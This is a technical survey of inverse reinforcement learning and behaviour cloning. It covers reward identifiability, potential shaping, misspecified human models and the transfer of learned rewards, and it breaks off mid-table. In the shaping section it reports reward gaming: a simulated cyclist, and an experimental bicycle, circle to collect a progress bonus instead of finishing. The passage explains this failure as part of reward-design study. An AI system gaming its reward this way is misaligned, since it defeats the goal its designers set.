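Take three cells in a row, numbered 1 to 3. The agent can go left or right, a move into a wall leaves it where it is, and γ is 0.9. The expert always goes right, so it reaches cell 3 and stays there.

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards explain a policy when the reward depends only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P₁ the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, Pₐ the matrix under another action *a*, and I the identity matrix. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: the expert's policy is optimal if and only if, in every state and for every other action,

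(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. If the three cells have rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃, it comes down to

r₂ ≤ r₃ and r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃.

A reward of 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere passes this test. So do (−5, −1, 2) and (0.8, 0, 1), which makes cell 1 nearly as good as cell 3. The zero reward passes in every task, because any matrix multiplied by zero gives zero. Adding two rewards that pass, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another that passes.

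In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell choose among these rewards by maximising the total margin between the expert's action and the next-best one, minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the reward in each state. The penalty favours rewards that are exactly zero in all but a few states.

In the row of cells, the margins in the condition above add up to 3.8r₃ − 1.8r₂ − 2r₁. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the choice depends on the penalty as follows.

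| Penalty per unit of reward | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expert's behaviour is the same in all four rows, so the designer's penalty determines whether the expert appears to dislike cells 1 and 2. If the penalty is too large, the recovered reward is zero again.

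Komanduru and Honorio's method picks the smallest reward that gives every action a fixed margin. They prove that, with enough samples to estimate the dynamics, the method finds a reward that explains the expert's policy under the true dynamics, provided that some reward makes that policy strictly better than the alternatives. The reward it finds may still be far from the expert's own. For *n* states, *k* actions and a margin of β, the number of samples needed grows like n² log(nk)/β².

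### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. Give each state *s* any number Φ(s), its *potential*, and replace the reward for each move from *s* to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a state's potential on entering and loses it on leaving. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel as in the proof of the performance difference lemma, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's value from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. If runs end, the final state needs a potential of zero.

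Suppose the true reward in the row of cells is 1 for each step that starts in cell 3. The table shows two different sets of potentials added to this reward, with each set listed in cell order.

| Move | True reward | With potentials 0, 10, 0 | With potentials 8.1, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −10 | −1.71 |
| 3 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
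| 3 to 2 | 1 | 10 | −0.9 |

With the first set, the agent does better by staying in cell 3 for two steps, which earns 1.9, than by stepping back into cell 2 and returning, which earns 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The reward of 10 for stepping back makes the agent appear to like cell 2, but leaving it gives −10 at the next step. The true reward gives the same totals.

The second set of potentials is the expert's state values. Each entry in the last column is then the return lost by a deviation, with a minus sign, so an agent can find the best policy by looking one step ahead. The column does not show that cell 3 was the goal.

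Other additions to a reward can change the best policy. Klassen's slides (2016) describe a cyclist who loses 1 point per move and receives a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forwards and back again earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the cyclist can earn more by repeating this for ever than by finishing. The slides also cite an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle with a similar bonus circled its starting point. If the cyclist's bonus came from a potential, each move back would lose a further 3 points, and the round trip would lose 2 points overall, as it did without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell prove that potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task.

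Within a single environment, many more rewards share the same best policies. According to Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, one can assign any value to each state and then choose any reward under which the optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short, by any amount. An expert that never errs therefore reveals which actions are best but not how much worse the others are.

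### What a noisy expert reveals

The expert's mistakes provide some of this missing information if the observer knows how the frequency of a mistake depends on how much reward it loses. In the maximum causal entropy model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's value and λ sets how random the expert's choices are. With λ = 1, an expert that chooses one action 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent must value the first about 1 point more, since log(73/27) ≈ 1.

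Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits such an expert. For any function *v* of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy π and has *v* as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The theorem assumes that the expert follows the noise model exactly and gives every action a positive probability, and that the observer knows λ, γ, the dynamics and the whole policy. Even then, any *v* fits the policy. The row of cells has six unknown rewards, one for each action in each cell. The policy supplies only three independent probabilities, one per cell, so three numbers remain undetermined.

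Setting *v* to zero gives λ log π(a | s), the reward that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used to show that unrestricted IRL is equivalent to cloning. This reward describes an expert that cares only about the present step. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum entropy methods make this assumption implicitly.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a learner with the correct noise model will find a reward that ranks all policies in the environment in the same order as the true reward.

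### A second environment or discount factor

To remove the free function *v*, the observer has to separate what the expert gains now from what it expects to gain later. The observer can do this by comparing two experts that have the same reward but discount future rewards at different rates.

Suppose two experts each choose between a prize worth *x* now and a prize worth *y* one step later, with all other rewards known to be zero and λ = 1. The log-odds of taking the first prize are x − γy. A patient expert with γ = 0.9 takes it 38 per cent of the time (log-odds of −0.5), and an impatient one with γ = 0.5 takes it 82 per cent of the time (log-odds of 1.5). Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.4y = 2, so *y* is 5 and *x* is 4. The observer could not have worked out both numbers from either expert alone.

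Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two experts that follow the noise model and share a reward. If the experts' discount factors or dynamics differ enough, at most one reward explains both policies, up to a constant. The observer can check whether they differ enough by using the dynamics and discount factors to test a condition on a set of linear equations. The row of cells meets this condition if the observer watches the same expert again after someone swaps the left and right controls.

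Settings that differ only slightly are of little practical use. If the discount factors in the prize example were 0.90 and 0.89, an error of 0.05 in the difference between the log-odds would change the estimate of *y* by 5. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error would change it by 0.125.

A deadline can help in the same way. At the last step, a noisy expert has no future to consider, so its choices reflect only the immediate reward. If the reward is the same at every step, comparing these choices with earlier ones shows how much the future mattered. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which environments allow the reward to be identified. Cao and colleagues extend this and other earlier results, giving exact conditions for identifying the reward in tasks with a fixed number of steps and for identifying rewards that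 don't depend on the action.

When the experts are human, watching the same driver in two cities is more realistic than finding two people who differ only in patience. But the driver's reward and pattern of mistakes would still have to be the same in both cities.

### Separating goals from mistakes

All these theorems require the observer to know how the expert turns a reward into actions, a rule that researchers call the *planner*. Nobody knows a person's planner exactly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that the planner and the reward cannot both be learned from the same behaviour without further assumptions.

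Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, summarise the proof in one step. Whatever the reward, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. Other combinations of planner and reward fit equally well, as in the row of cells:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finds the best policy | 1 in cell 3 |
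| Finds the worst policy | −1 in cell 3 |
| Always goes right | Any |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for going right, 0 for going left |

The first two combinations predict the same behaviour in every environment, so no further observation can distinguish them. An assistant that accepted the second combination and planned well for its reward would avoid cell 3.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't help recover the reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. The policy's shortest description is at most slightly longer than that of the true planner and reward together, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. The last two rows of the table need only the policy and a few fixed lines of code, and the second row needs only two changes of sign, so these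 false explanations can never be much more complex than the true one.

The second part of the argument is that the true explanation may well be more complex than the false ones, because it has to separate what a person wants from what they do by mistake. A program that only reproduces the behaviour does not need this distinction. The added complexity depends on which explanations people consider reasonable, so this part is harder to make precise than the first.

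Shah and colleagues accept the theorem and look for assumptions weak enough to be realistic. They first assume that people plan in the same way in similar environments. This rules out arbitrary changes of planner but not a planner that always finds the worst policy. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. The second assumption fits everyday experience, where people can often recognise a mistake because they know roughly what others want.

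Shah and colleagues tested both versions with simulated experts on small grids. Some experts were impatient, some misjudged risks, and some planned only a few steps ahead. A neural network learned the planner, and the researchers then searched for the reward that best explained each expert's policy. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network was a much less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this made the inferred rewards worse by more than learning the biases improved them. The researchers recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases. They also doubt that people have the same biases in every task, which their first assumption requires.

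These replies avoid the theorem by using information from outside the observed behaviour. Someone who only wants to predict the expert in the same environment doesn't need that information, because all four explanations in the table predict the same actions.

### How wrong models mislead

Most IRL methods assume that the expert is optimal apart from random noise. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways this assumption can lead to false conclusions about what a person wants.

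The same recorded action can be explained by different preferences. A person may walk to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes people know everything about their surroundings cannot explain the trip by a wish for coffee and may infer that the person likes walking. Similarly, someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects.

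Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never. But people often give too much weight to the present. Suppose Alice divides any effort or reward that is *d* days away by 1 + *d*, and the reward for finishing arrives on a fixed date. If working today takes 1 unit of effort, working tomorrow seems to take only 0.5, so each day she decides to start tomorrow. On the last day she can't wait any longer, and she works if she cares enough about the result.

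Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on this example with two models. The first assumed that Alice was noisy but otherwise optimal. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now explained all her behaviour as noise. The second model allowed for Alice's bias towards the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

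A wrong reward can also predict almost every action. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts their actions correctly on 99 days. A model that includes the true goal but makes two small mistakes about the person's plans is correct on only 98, so choosing the model that predicts more actions correctly would favour the false reward.

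### How large the errors can be

Skalse and Abate's two papers on misspecification examine what happens to the inferred reward when the observer's model of the expert is wrong. In the 2024 paper, they measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. For each reward, they take the smallest version that can be reached by shaping and by changes that keep the average for each state and action the same, then scale it to length 1. Half the distance between the two scaled rewards is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if one is the exact opposite of the other.

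Under the usual noise models, the inferred reward is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true reward only if the expert behaves exactly as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. Human mistakes have no general reason to meet this condition. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

Suppose an expert presses the left of two buttons 50.5 per cent of the time because it is worth 0.02 points more, with λ = 1. A slight habit of favouring the right hand could reduce this to 49.5 per cent. The observer would then infer that the right-hand button is better, and the distance between the true and inferred rewards would be 1, the maximum. But always pressing the right-hand button would lose only 0.02 points per press. Because the measure ignores the scale of the rewards, a large distance doesn't always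 mean a large loss.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can distort the size of a reward. In the prize example, an observer who knows that the first prize is worth 4 but believes the patient expert's γ is 0.5 would value the later prize at 9 instead of 5.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although their first theorem is negative. For any recorded data in a task with continuous actions, they can construct an expert that differs from the observer's model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state but leads the observer to infer a very wrong reward. The construction changes the expert's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

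Their second theorem concerns more regular behaviour. Let θ be the true reward's parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. On average over possible recordings,

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × model error.

The model error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the model's, over the states the expert visits. The constant *c* comes from assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least *c*. Hong and colleagues assume this for both the expert and the model, and also assume that only one set of parameters fits the expert best.

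Suppose the expert makes a single choice between two actions, θ is the difference in their rewards, and *p* is the probability that the expert chooses the better one. Then *c* is the smallest permitted value of p(1 − p). If *p* can reach 90 per cent, *c* is 0.09 and the bound is about 22 times the model error. If *p* can reach 99 per cent, the bound is about 202 times the model error. The bound is therefore weakest for experts that rarely make mistakes.

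Hong and colleagues tested several artificial biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and also used human demonstrations. When their conditions were likely to hold, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. They also describe a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails.

Skalse and Abate object that real tasks usually have many best-fitting rewards, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity should hold. They also object to measuring errors by the distance between parameters, because two rewards with tiny parameters can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders.

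The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues' conditions exclude the most problematic cases. If every change in the reward's parameters clearly affects behaviour, a small error in modelling behaviour means a small error in the reward. A short list of well-chosen features may meet this condition, but a separate reward for every state and action violates it, because potential shaping alone can change those rewards without changing behaviour.

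### When a wrong reward is harmless

A wrong reward does no harm if the agent uses it in the expert's environment, the reward has the same best policies as the true one, and the planner finds one of them. If the planner might return a policy that isn't the best, the reward must also rank the other policies correctly. In the example of the nurses who always gave the pill in the morning, IRL could find a reward that ranks two pills a day above one in the evening. A perfect planner would still choose one pill in the morning, but an imperfect planner could choose the dangerous option of two pills a day.

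Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best if the agent can affect the length of the run. In the 10 by 10 grid, each move has a reward of −1. Adding 2 makes this +1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

A harmless error in the recovered reward can cause failure when the environment changes. Suppose IRL explains the expert's behaviour in the row of cells using the last column of the shaping table as rewards for actions, with 0 for "right" in every cell and a penalty for "left". If someone then swaps the controls, so that "right" moves the agent left, an agent with this reward still chooses "right". Starting from cell 1, it walks into the wall for ever and earns nothing, while an agent with the true reward would choose "left" and earn 8.1.

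If the rewards are attached to the moves between cells instead, the agent reaches cell 3 even with the controls swapped, because the potentials cancel under any dynamics. But an expert that always goes right makes only three of the six moves in the table, so an observer without a noise model has to guess the rewards for the other three.

The cancellation also requires the discount factor to stay the same. With the potentials 0, 10, 0 and a planner that uses γ = 0.5, going back and forth between cells 3 and 2 appears to be worth 6.7, and staying in cell 3 only 2. The agent would therefore leave the only cell with a true reward.

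A small error in the reward may also cause a large loss in performance in a new environment. Hong and colleagues limit their theorem to the error in the reward's parameters because they could not bound the loss in performance without knowing the new dynamics.

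## Does a learned reward work better than a copied policy in new situations?

A learned reward can outperform a copied policy when the dynamics or the starting point change, because the agent can make a new plan to reach the same goal. This works only if the reward still describes the goal under the new conditions, and many rewards that explain the expert's behaviour do not.

Suppose a cell halfway along the bottom row of the 10 by 10 grid is blocked. An agent that copies the expert's policy of moving right until the last column, then up, will keep walking into the obstacle and never reach the goal. An agent with the reward of −1 per move can plan a route that moves up before the obstacle and still reaches the goal in 18 moves.

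An agent that plans with the old map may also choose the route the obstacle blocks, so it needs an up-to-date model of the dynamics or a chance to practise. If the goal moves, the reward remains correct only if it depends on something that moves with the goal, such as the cell's colour, rather than on a position.

### A scale from copying to planning

MacGlashan and Littman (2015), in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, treat copying and planning as two ends of one scale. Their agent looks a fixed number of steps *h* ahead, takes the best first step, and then looks *h* steps ahead again from its new state. Its action-values are

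Q_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV_{h−1}(s′) ], with V₀ = 0,

where V_{h−1} is the best total over the remaining *h* − 1 steps. The learning algorithm searches for the reward under which such an agent would most probably have produced the demonstrations.

With a long horizon, the method is ordinary IRL. With a horizon of 0, the agent cannot look ahead, so MacGlashan and Littman use the reward to score each action directly, which amounts to behaviour cloning. For horizons in between, planning time depends on the horizon, not on the length of the task.

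The first test was a 30 by 30 grid with coloured cells. The expert earned 1 for reaching a blue cell and lost 10 for entering a red, green or purple one. After four demonstrations, the learner started from two new cells, then from a familiar one with the blue cell moved. The table shows how many obstacles each learner hit, with F meaning that it did not reach the goal. The decision tree is a standard classifier that copies actions.

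| Learner | New start 1 | New start 2 | Moved goal | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1 | 4 | F | 0.27 |
| Horizon 0 | F | F | F | 0.40 |
| Horizon 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Horizon 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.68 |
| Horizon 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |

Looking a single step ahead was enough to reach the goal in all three tests, and looking 45 steps ahead was enough to avoid every obstacle. But the learners also used different features. The learner with a horizon of 45 had features only for the colour of the agent's cell, while those with shorter horizons also had the distance to the nearest cell of each colour. The table covers only three tests on one map.

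### Why a short horizon ties the reward to the old environment

IRL needed the distance features at shorter horizons because the true reward gives a short-sighted agent almost no guidance. From most cells, every neighbouring cell has a reward of 0, so an agent that looks one step ahead has no reason to prefer any direction. IRL therefore has to find a reward that rises steadily towards the goal. For a horizon of 1, one such reward has the same shape as the expert's value function. For a horizon of 0, the reward may resemble the Q-function. MacGlashan and Littman found that even with a horizon of 6, the learned reward looked more like the value function than like the true reward.

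A value function depends on the old dynamics, so it can mislead the agent when they change. Suppose the goal lies across a bridge, and the learned reward is 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10 in the last four cells of the route, with the bridge at 9. If the bridge closes, an agent that looks one step ahead walks to the cell worth 8.1 and stops there, because the cell behind it has a lower reward. An agent with the true reward and a long horizon takes another road. In the coloured grid, the short-sighted learners could follow the goal when it moved because the distance to the nearest blue cell changed too.

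Two further tasks had less regular results. In the first, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One demonstration showed this rocking, and the other started high on the back slope and drove forwards. In the second, a spacecraft had to reach a landing pad, starting either between the two demonstrated starting points or much further away. The table gives the number of steps each learner took, so lower is better. The classifier is the decision tree for the car and logistic regression for the spacecraft.

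| Learner | Car, rocking shown | Car, no rocking shown | Spacecraft, near start | Spacecraft, far start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 115 | F | 34 | F |
| Horizon 0 | 107 | F | F | F |
| Horizon 1 | 134 | 147 | 184 | 242 |
| Longest horizon tested (4 and 5) | 139 | 141 | 57 | 72 |

Copying worked best where the demonstrations covered the test situation well. From the near start, logistic regression almost exactly repeated one of the expert's flights. From the far start, and with the unhelpful car demonstration, both forms of copying failed, but every method that looked ahead succeeded.

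The car's success with a horizon of 1 was partly luck, because the learned reward had nothing to do with the need for momentum. The demonstration car moved slowest on the back slope, where it started, so the learned reward favoured that slope whenever the car was slow or rolling backwards. This sent the car back for another run-up each time it lost speed.

### Horizons in larger tasks

In *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) extended the approach to simulated robots with continuous movements. They learned a reward from demonstrations without noise, then added random noise to the controls and trained a new policy on that reward. GAIL produces no reusable reward, so they ran its policy unchanged. They also tested f-IRL, another IRL method. The table gives scores as a percentage of the expert's score without noise, for a one-legged hopper and a two-legged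 walker.

| Method | Hopper: no noise | Mild | Strong | Walker: no noise | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receding-horizon IRL | 95 | 80 | 67 | 99 | 80 | 69 |
| f-IRL | 96 | 65 | 62 | 99 | 60 | 22 |
| GAIL, copied policy | 82 | 7 | 6 | 50 | 2 | 2 |

Unlike the copied policy, the reward learners practised in the noise. The transfer argument predicts this advantage, but practising requires a simulator of the new conditions. The gap also has other causes. Even when GAIL learned from demonstrations recorded under strong noise, it reached only 24 per cent of the expert's score on the hopper, compared with 96 per cent for receding-horizon IRL. The learned rewards did not always work well under strong noise either. On a four-legged robot, the score of receding-horizon IRL fell from 86 to 15 per cent.

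Beyond a certain point, lengthening the horizon improved the final score little. On the hopper, whose runs last 1,000 steps, horizons of 5, 20 and 100 steps led to final scores of about 1,100, 3,072 and 3,083. The 100-step horizon needed more than ten times as much practice as the 20-step horizon to pass 3,000.

A short horizon can even be the better choice when demonstrations are scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner use a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's true γ, which has much the same effect as a shorter horizon. With N demonstrated state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and R, they bound the value gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

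2R/(1 − γ̂)² × √( log(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N ) + R(γ − γ̂) / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ̂) ).

|S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for some permitted reward at γ̂. The first term, the error from having too little data, grows with γ̂. The second term, the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, shrinks to zero as γ̂ approaches γ. The best γ̂ may therefore lie between 0 and γ.

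The bound shows the direction of this trade-off but is too loose to estimate its size. If γ is 0.99 and γ̂ is 0.9, the second term alone is 90R, and no policy can earn more than 100R. The argument that |Π| grows with γ̂ also holds only if the possible rewards are restricted. Otherwise, for any policy, a reward for taking that policy's actions makes it optimal at every discount factor, so |Π| doesn't grow.

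In experiments on four kinds of grid task with a true γ of 0.99, the best γ̂ was below 0.99 for every amount of data and for both IRL algorithms tested. Xu and colleagues counted the states in which the learner chose a different action from the expert, so they measured action agreement, not value. They also kept the dynamics the same. A short horizon may therefore help a learner match the expert in states that the demonstrations missed, but still leave it with a reward that fails when the environment changes.

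### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) tries to remove the old dynamics from the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from GAIL's contest between learner and discriminator, but give the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f / ( exp f + π(a | s) ), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

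where π is the learner's current policy. The term *g* depends only on the state and serves as the reward. The term *h* is a potential, which can absorb any shaping. After training, the designer keeps *g*, discards *h*, and trains a new policy on *g* in the new environment.

Without this split, *f* is the reward. At the end of training, *f* equals the advantage, which is the negative of the reward lost by deviating from the expert, so it rewards the agent for doing what the expert would have done in the old environment. In several experiments, agents trained on such a reward mimicked the expert even where the expert's actions no longer worked.

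Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward which explains the expert's behaviour leads to the right policy under any dynamics. The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The true reward also depends only on the state.
- The expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the learned reward reproduces its policy exactly.
- The training environment is "decomposable": anyone who knows the sum of a function of the present state and a function of the next state can work out both functions, up to a constant.

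The third assumption fails on a board coloured like a chessboard, where the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step. With γ = 0.9, adding 1.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1.9 from every white one is potential shaping, so it doesn't change how policies rank. The altered reward still depends only on the state. If the agent is later allowed to stand still, it can stay on a black square and collect the added 1.9 at every step. Letting the agent stand still during training would have exposed the difference between the original and altered rewards.

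Fu and colleagues tested transfer on two tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose wall was moved at test time. In the other, a four-legged robot had to walk to the right after its two front legs were disabled. Policies trained on the state-only rewards were optimal or close to it. Rewards that could also depend on actions failed in the new conditions, as did the policy copied by GAIL. On tasks where the environment did not change, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well.

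These tests suited the method, and the first assumption often fails elsewhere. For example, a driver who dislikes hard braking has a reward that depends on actions, which *g* cannot express. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), which also aims to learn rewards that still work when the dynamics change, notes that AIRL and f-IRL both rely on this assumption. AIRL can also fail when no transfer is involved. In the 2022 noise tests by Xu and colleagues, it scored at most 1 per cent of the expert's result on the hopper and the walker, even without noise.

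### When a new agent cannot learn from the reward

A learned reward may fail even if the environment doesn't change. Most methods train an agent alongside the reward, and researchers usually report how well that agent performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and scored the new agent by the true reward.

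The rewards were learned from comparisons between pairs of short runs, not from demonstrations. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, so human error played no part. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the first agent practised for between 1 million and 8 million steps while the reward was being learned, with 2,000 comparisons each time. More practice made the first agent better but the new agents worse.

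The likely reason is that a well-practised agent produces mostly good runs, so the comparisons contain little information about how to improve from bad running to good. A new agent starts out running badly, which is where the reward is least reliable. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and extra practice had no such effect in a small grid.

Another of their grids shows a different cause. It has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent rarely left that room, so the data hardly constrained the reward outside it, and the neural network sometimes gave outside cells a high value by accident. Some new agents did better than the first, but almost as many did much worse, with scores near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, these high values were lower and every new agent did at least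 as well as the first. The first agent's score hardly changed, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the improvement.

It is uncertain how far this applies to IRL. Demonstrations also cover few bad states, which suggests a similar risk, but McKinney and colleagues cite tests of f-IRL in which newly trained agents matched the expert.

### How different the training environments have to be

Watching experts in two environments can remove the ambiguity left by potential shaping, but the theorems showing this assume the observer knows both experts' policies exactly. With only recordings, a completely wrong reward can fit both experts almost perfectly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a two-state example in which the expert earns a reward of 1 for each step in the second state and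 the discount factor γ is 0.9.

In the first environment, actions do not affect the next state. In the second, one action in one state affects it slightly. Because the experts have almost no influence on their reward, the reversed reward of −1 explains their behaviour nearly as well as the true one. The two environments still satisfy the exact condition for identifying the reward, however slight the effect is. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.81 points, counting the bonus for random choices. Without that bonus, the reward can total at most 10.

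Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, instead of asking only whether they differ. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that shaping can hide. These sets are flat spaces, like planes, and the angle θ between them (strictly, the second principal angle) is small when the environments hide nearly the same changes. If each expert's performance under the learned reward is within ε of the best possible, then in any new environment

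loss ≤ ε / ( c sin²(θ/2) ),

where *c* depends on the task and the noise model. Reducing θ from 90 to 10 degrees makes the bound about 66 times as large.

A second theorem shows that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments whose dynamics are close enough to the original, even if the reward is not state-only. This is useful if a robot's joints wear slightly, for instance, but not if the robot loses its front legs.

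The bounds require extremely accurate rewards. For the usual entropy model, 1/c contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and a noise level of 1, this factor alone is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the conditions are sufficient for the worst case and may not be necessary. In their experiments, two experts crossed a grid, each with wind from a different direction. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward then worked better under a third wind and with the controls rearranged.

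### Copied policies that generalise

A copied policy can also cope with new situations if the demonstrations show how to act without knowing the answer. An expert who sees a whole maze walks straight to the exit, and a learner can memorise that route without learning to search. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, 2025) therefore hid part of the task from the people giving the demonstrations. The recordings still showed the full view, and the learner was an ordinary cloned policy with a memory of earlier steps.

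In two maze games, the "blindfolded" players saw only the area around their character. They took 51.6 steps on average to finish a maze, against 28.6 for players with a full view. Policies cloned from either group did about equally well on the 200 levels used for training. On new levels, the policy cloned from blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the full-view policy's score fell slightly. The blindfolded players' longer runs also provided more data, so Zisselman and colleagues trained another policy on 4,600 full-view runs, which had as many steps in total as 2,000 blindfolded runs. It still did poorly on new levels.

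They then taught a real robot arm to push pegs into holes of matching shape. The blindfold was either a mask over the hole in the camera image or random noise over the whole image. The table shows success rates in per cent after training on only the square and the star.

| What the person saw | Person's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 71 | 67 | 20 | 17 |
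| Mild noise | 96 | 100 | 88 | 96 | 79 |
| Moderate noise | 95 | 92 | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Heavy noise | 58 | 46 | 38 | 21 | 54 |
| Hole masked | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 96 |

With the mask, people had to find the hole by touch, and the robot learned a procedure that works for many shapes. Even on the shapes it had trained on, it did better than a policy that relied on sight, which small errors in lighting or control could disrupt.

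Zisselman and colleagues also bound the expected loss on new tasks. The generalisation term in the bound grows with √(I/m), where *m* is the number of demonstrated tasks and *I* measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour uses information about the particular task. Halving *I* therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, so it applies to the mazes but not the robot arm.

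The bound also has a term for the actions in which the blindfolded expert does worse than the best policy. This term can be zero if only reaching the goal matters. If every move subtracted 1 point, as in the 10 by 10 grid, the blindfolded players would score 23 points less per maze than the others, and a policy that copied them well would have much of the same shortfall.

The study shows that copying works poorly in new situations partly because of how people demonstrate. It did not test IRL, so its results can't be used to rank the two approaches. The blindfold also has to suit the task. If it hides too little, the expert has no reason to explore, and the results with heavy noise suggest that hiding too much leads to near-random movement.

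## How much does apprenticeship learning gain over copying, and what does it cost?

Apprenticeship learning can need many fewer demonstrations than copying in long tasks, but the learner has to practise in the environment or know its dynamics, and it needs much more computing time. How many demonstrations it saves depends on how many policies the learner has to consider. On many standard benchmarks it gains little, because plain behaviour cloning already performs close to the expert's level.

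### How many demonstrations a longer task needs

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues worked out how small a value gap a learner can guarantee in every task with S states and T steps (*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, 2020). The expert may act differently in the same state at different steps, so the learner has to find a separate action for each state and step. The table gives their results, without constant factors, for an expert that never randomises. The last two columns apply the guarantees to 100 states, 100,000 demonstrations and a reward of up to 1 point per step.

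| What the learner has | Guaranteed gap after *n* runs | No learner can guarantee less than | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | ST²/n | ST²/n | 10 | 40 |
| An expert to query during its own runs | ST²/n | ST²/n | 10 | 40 |
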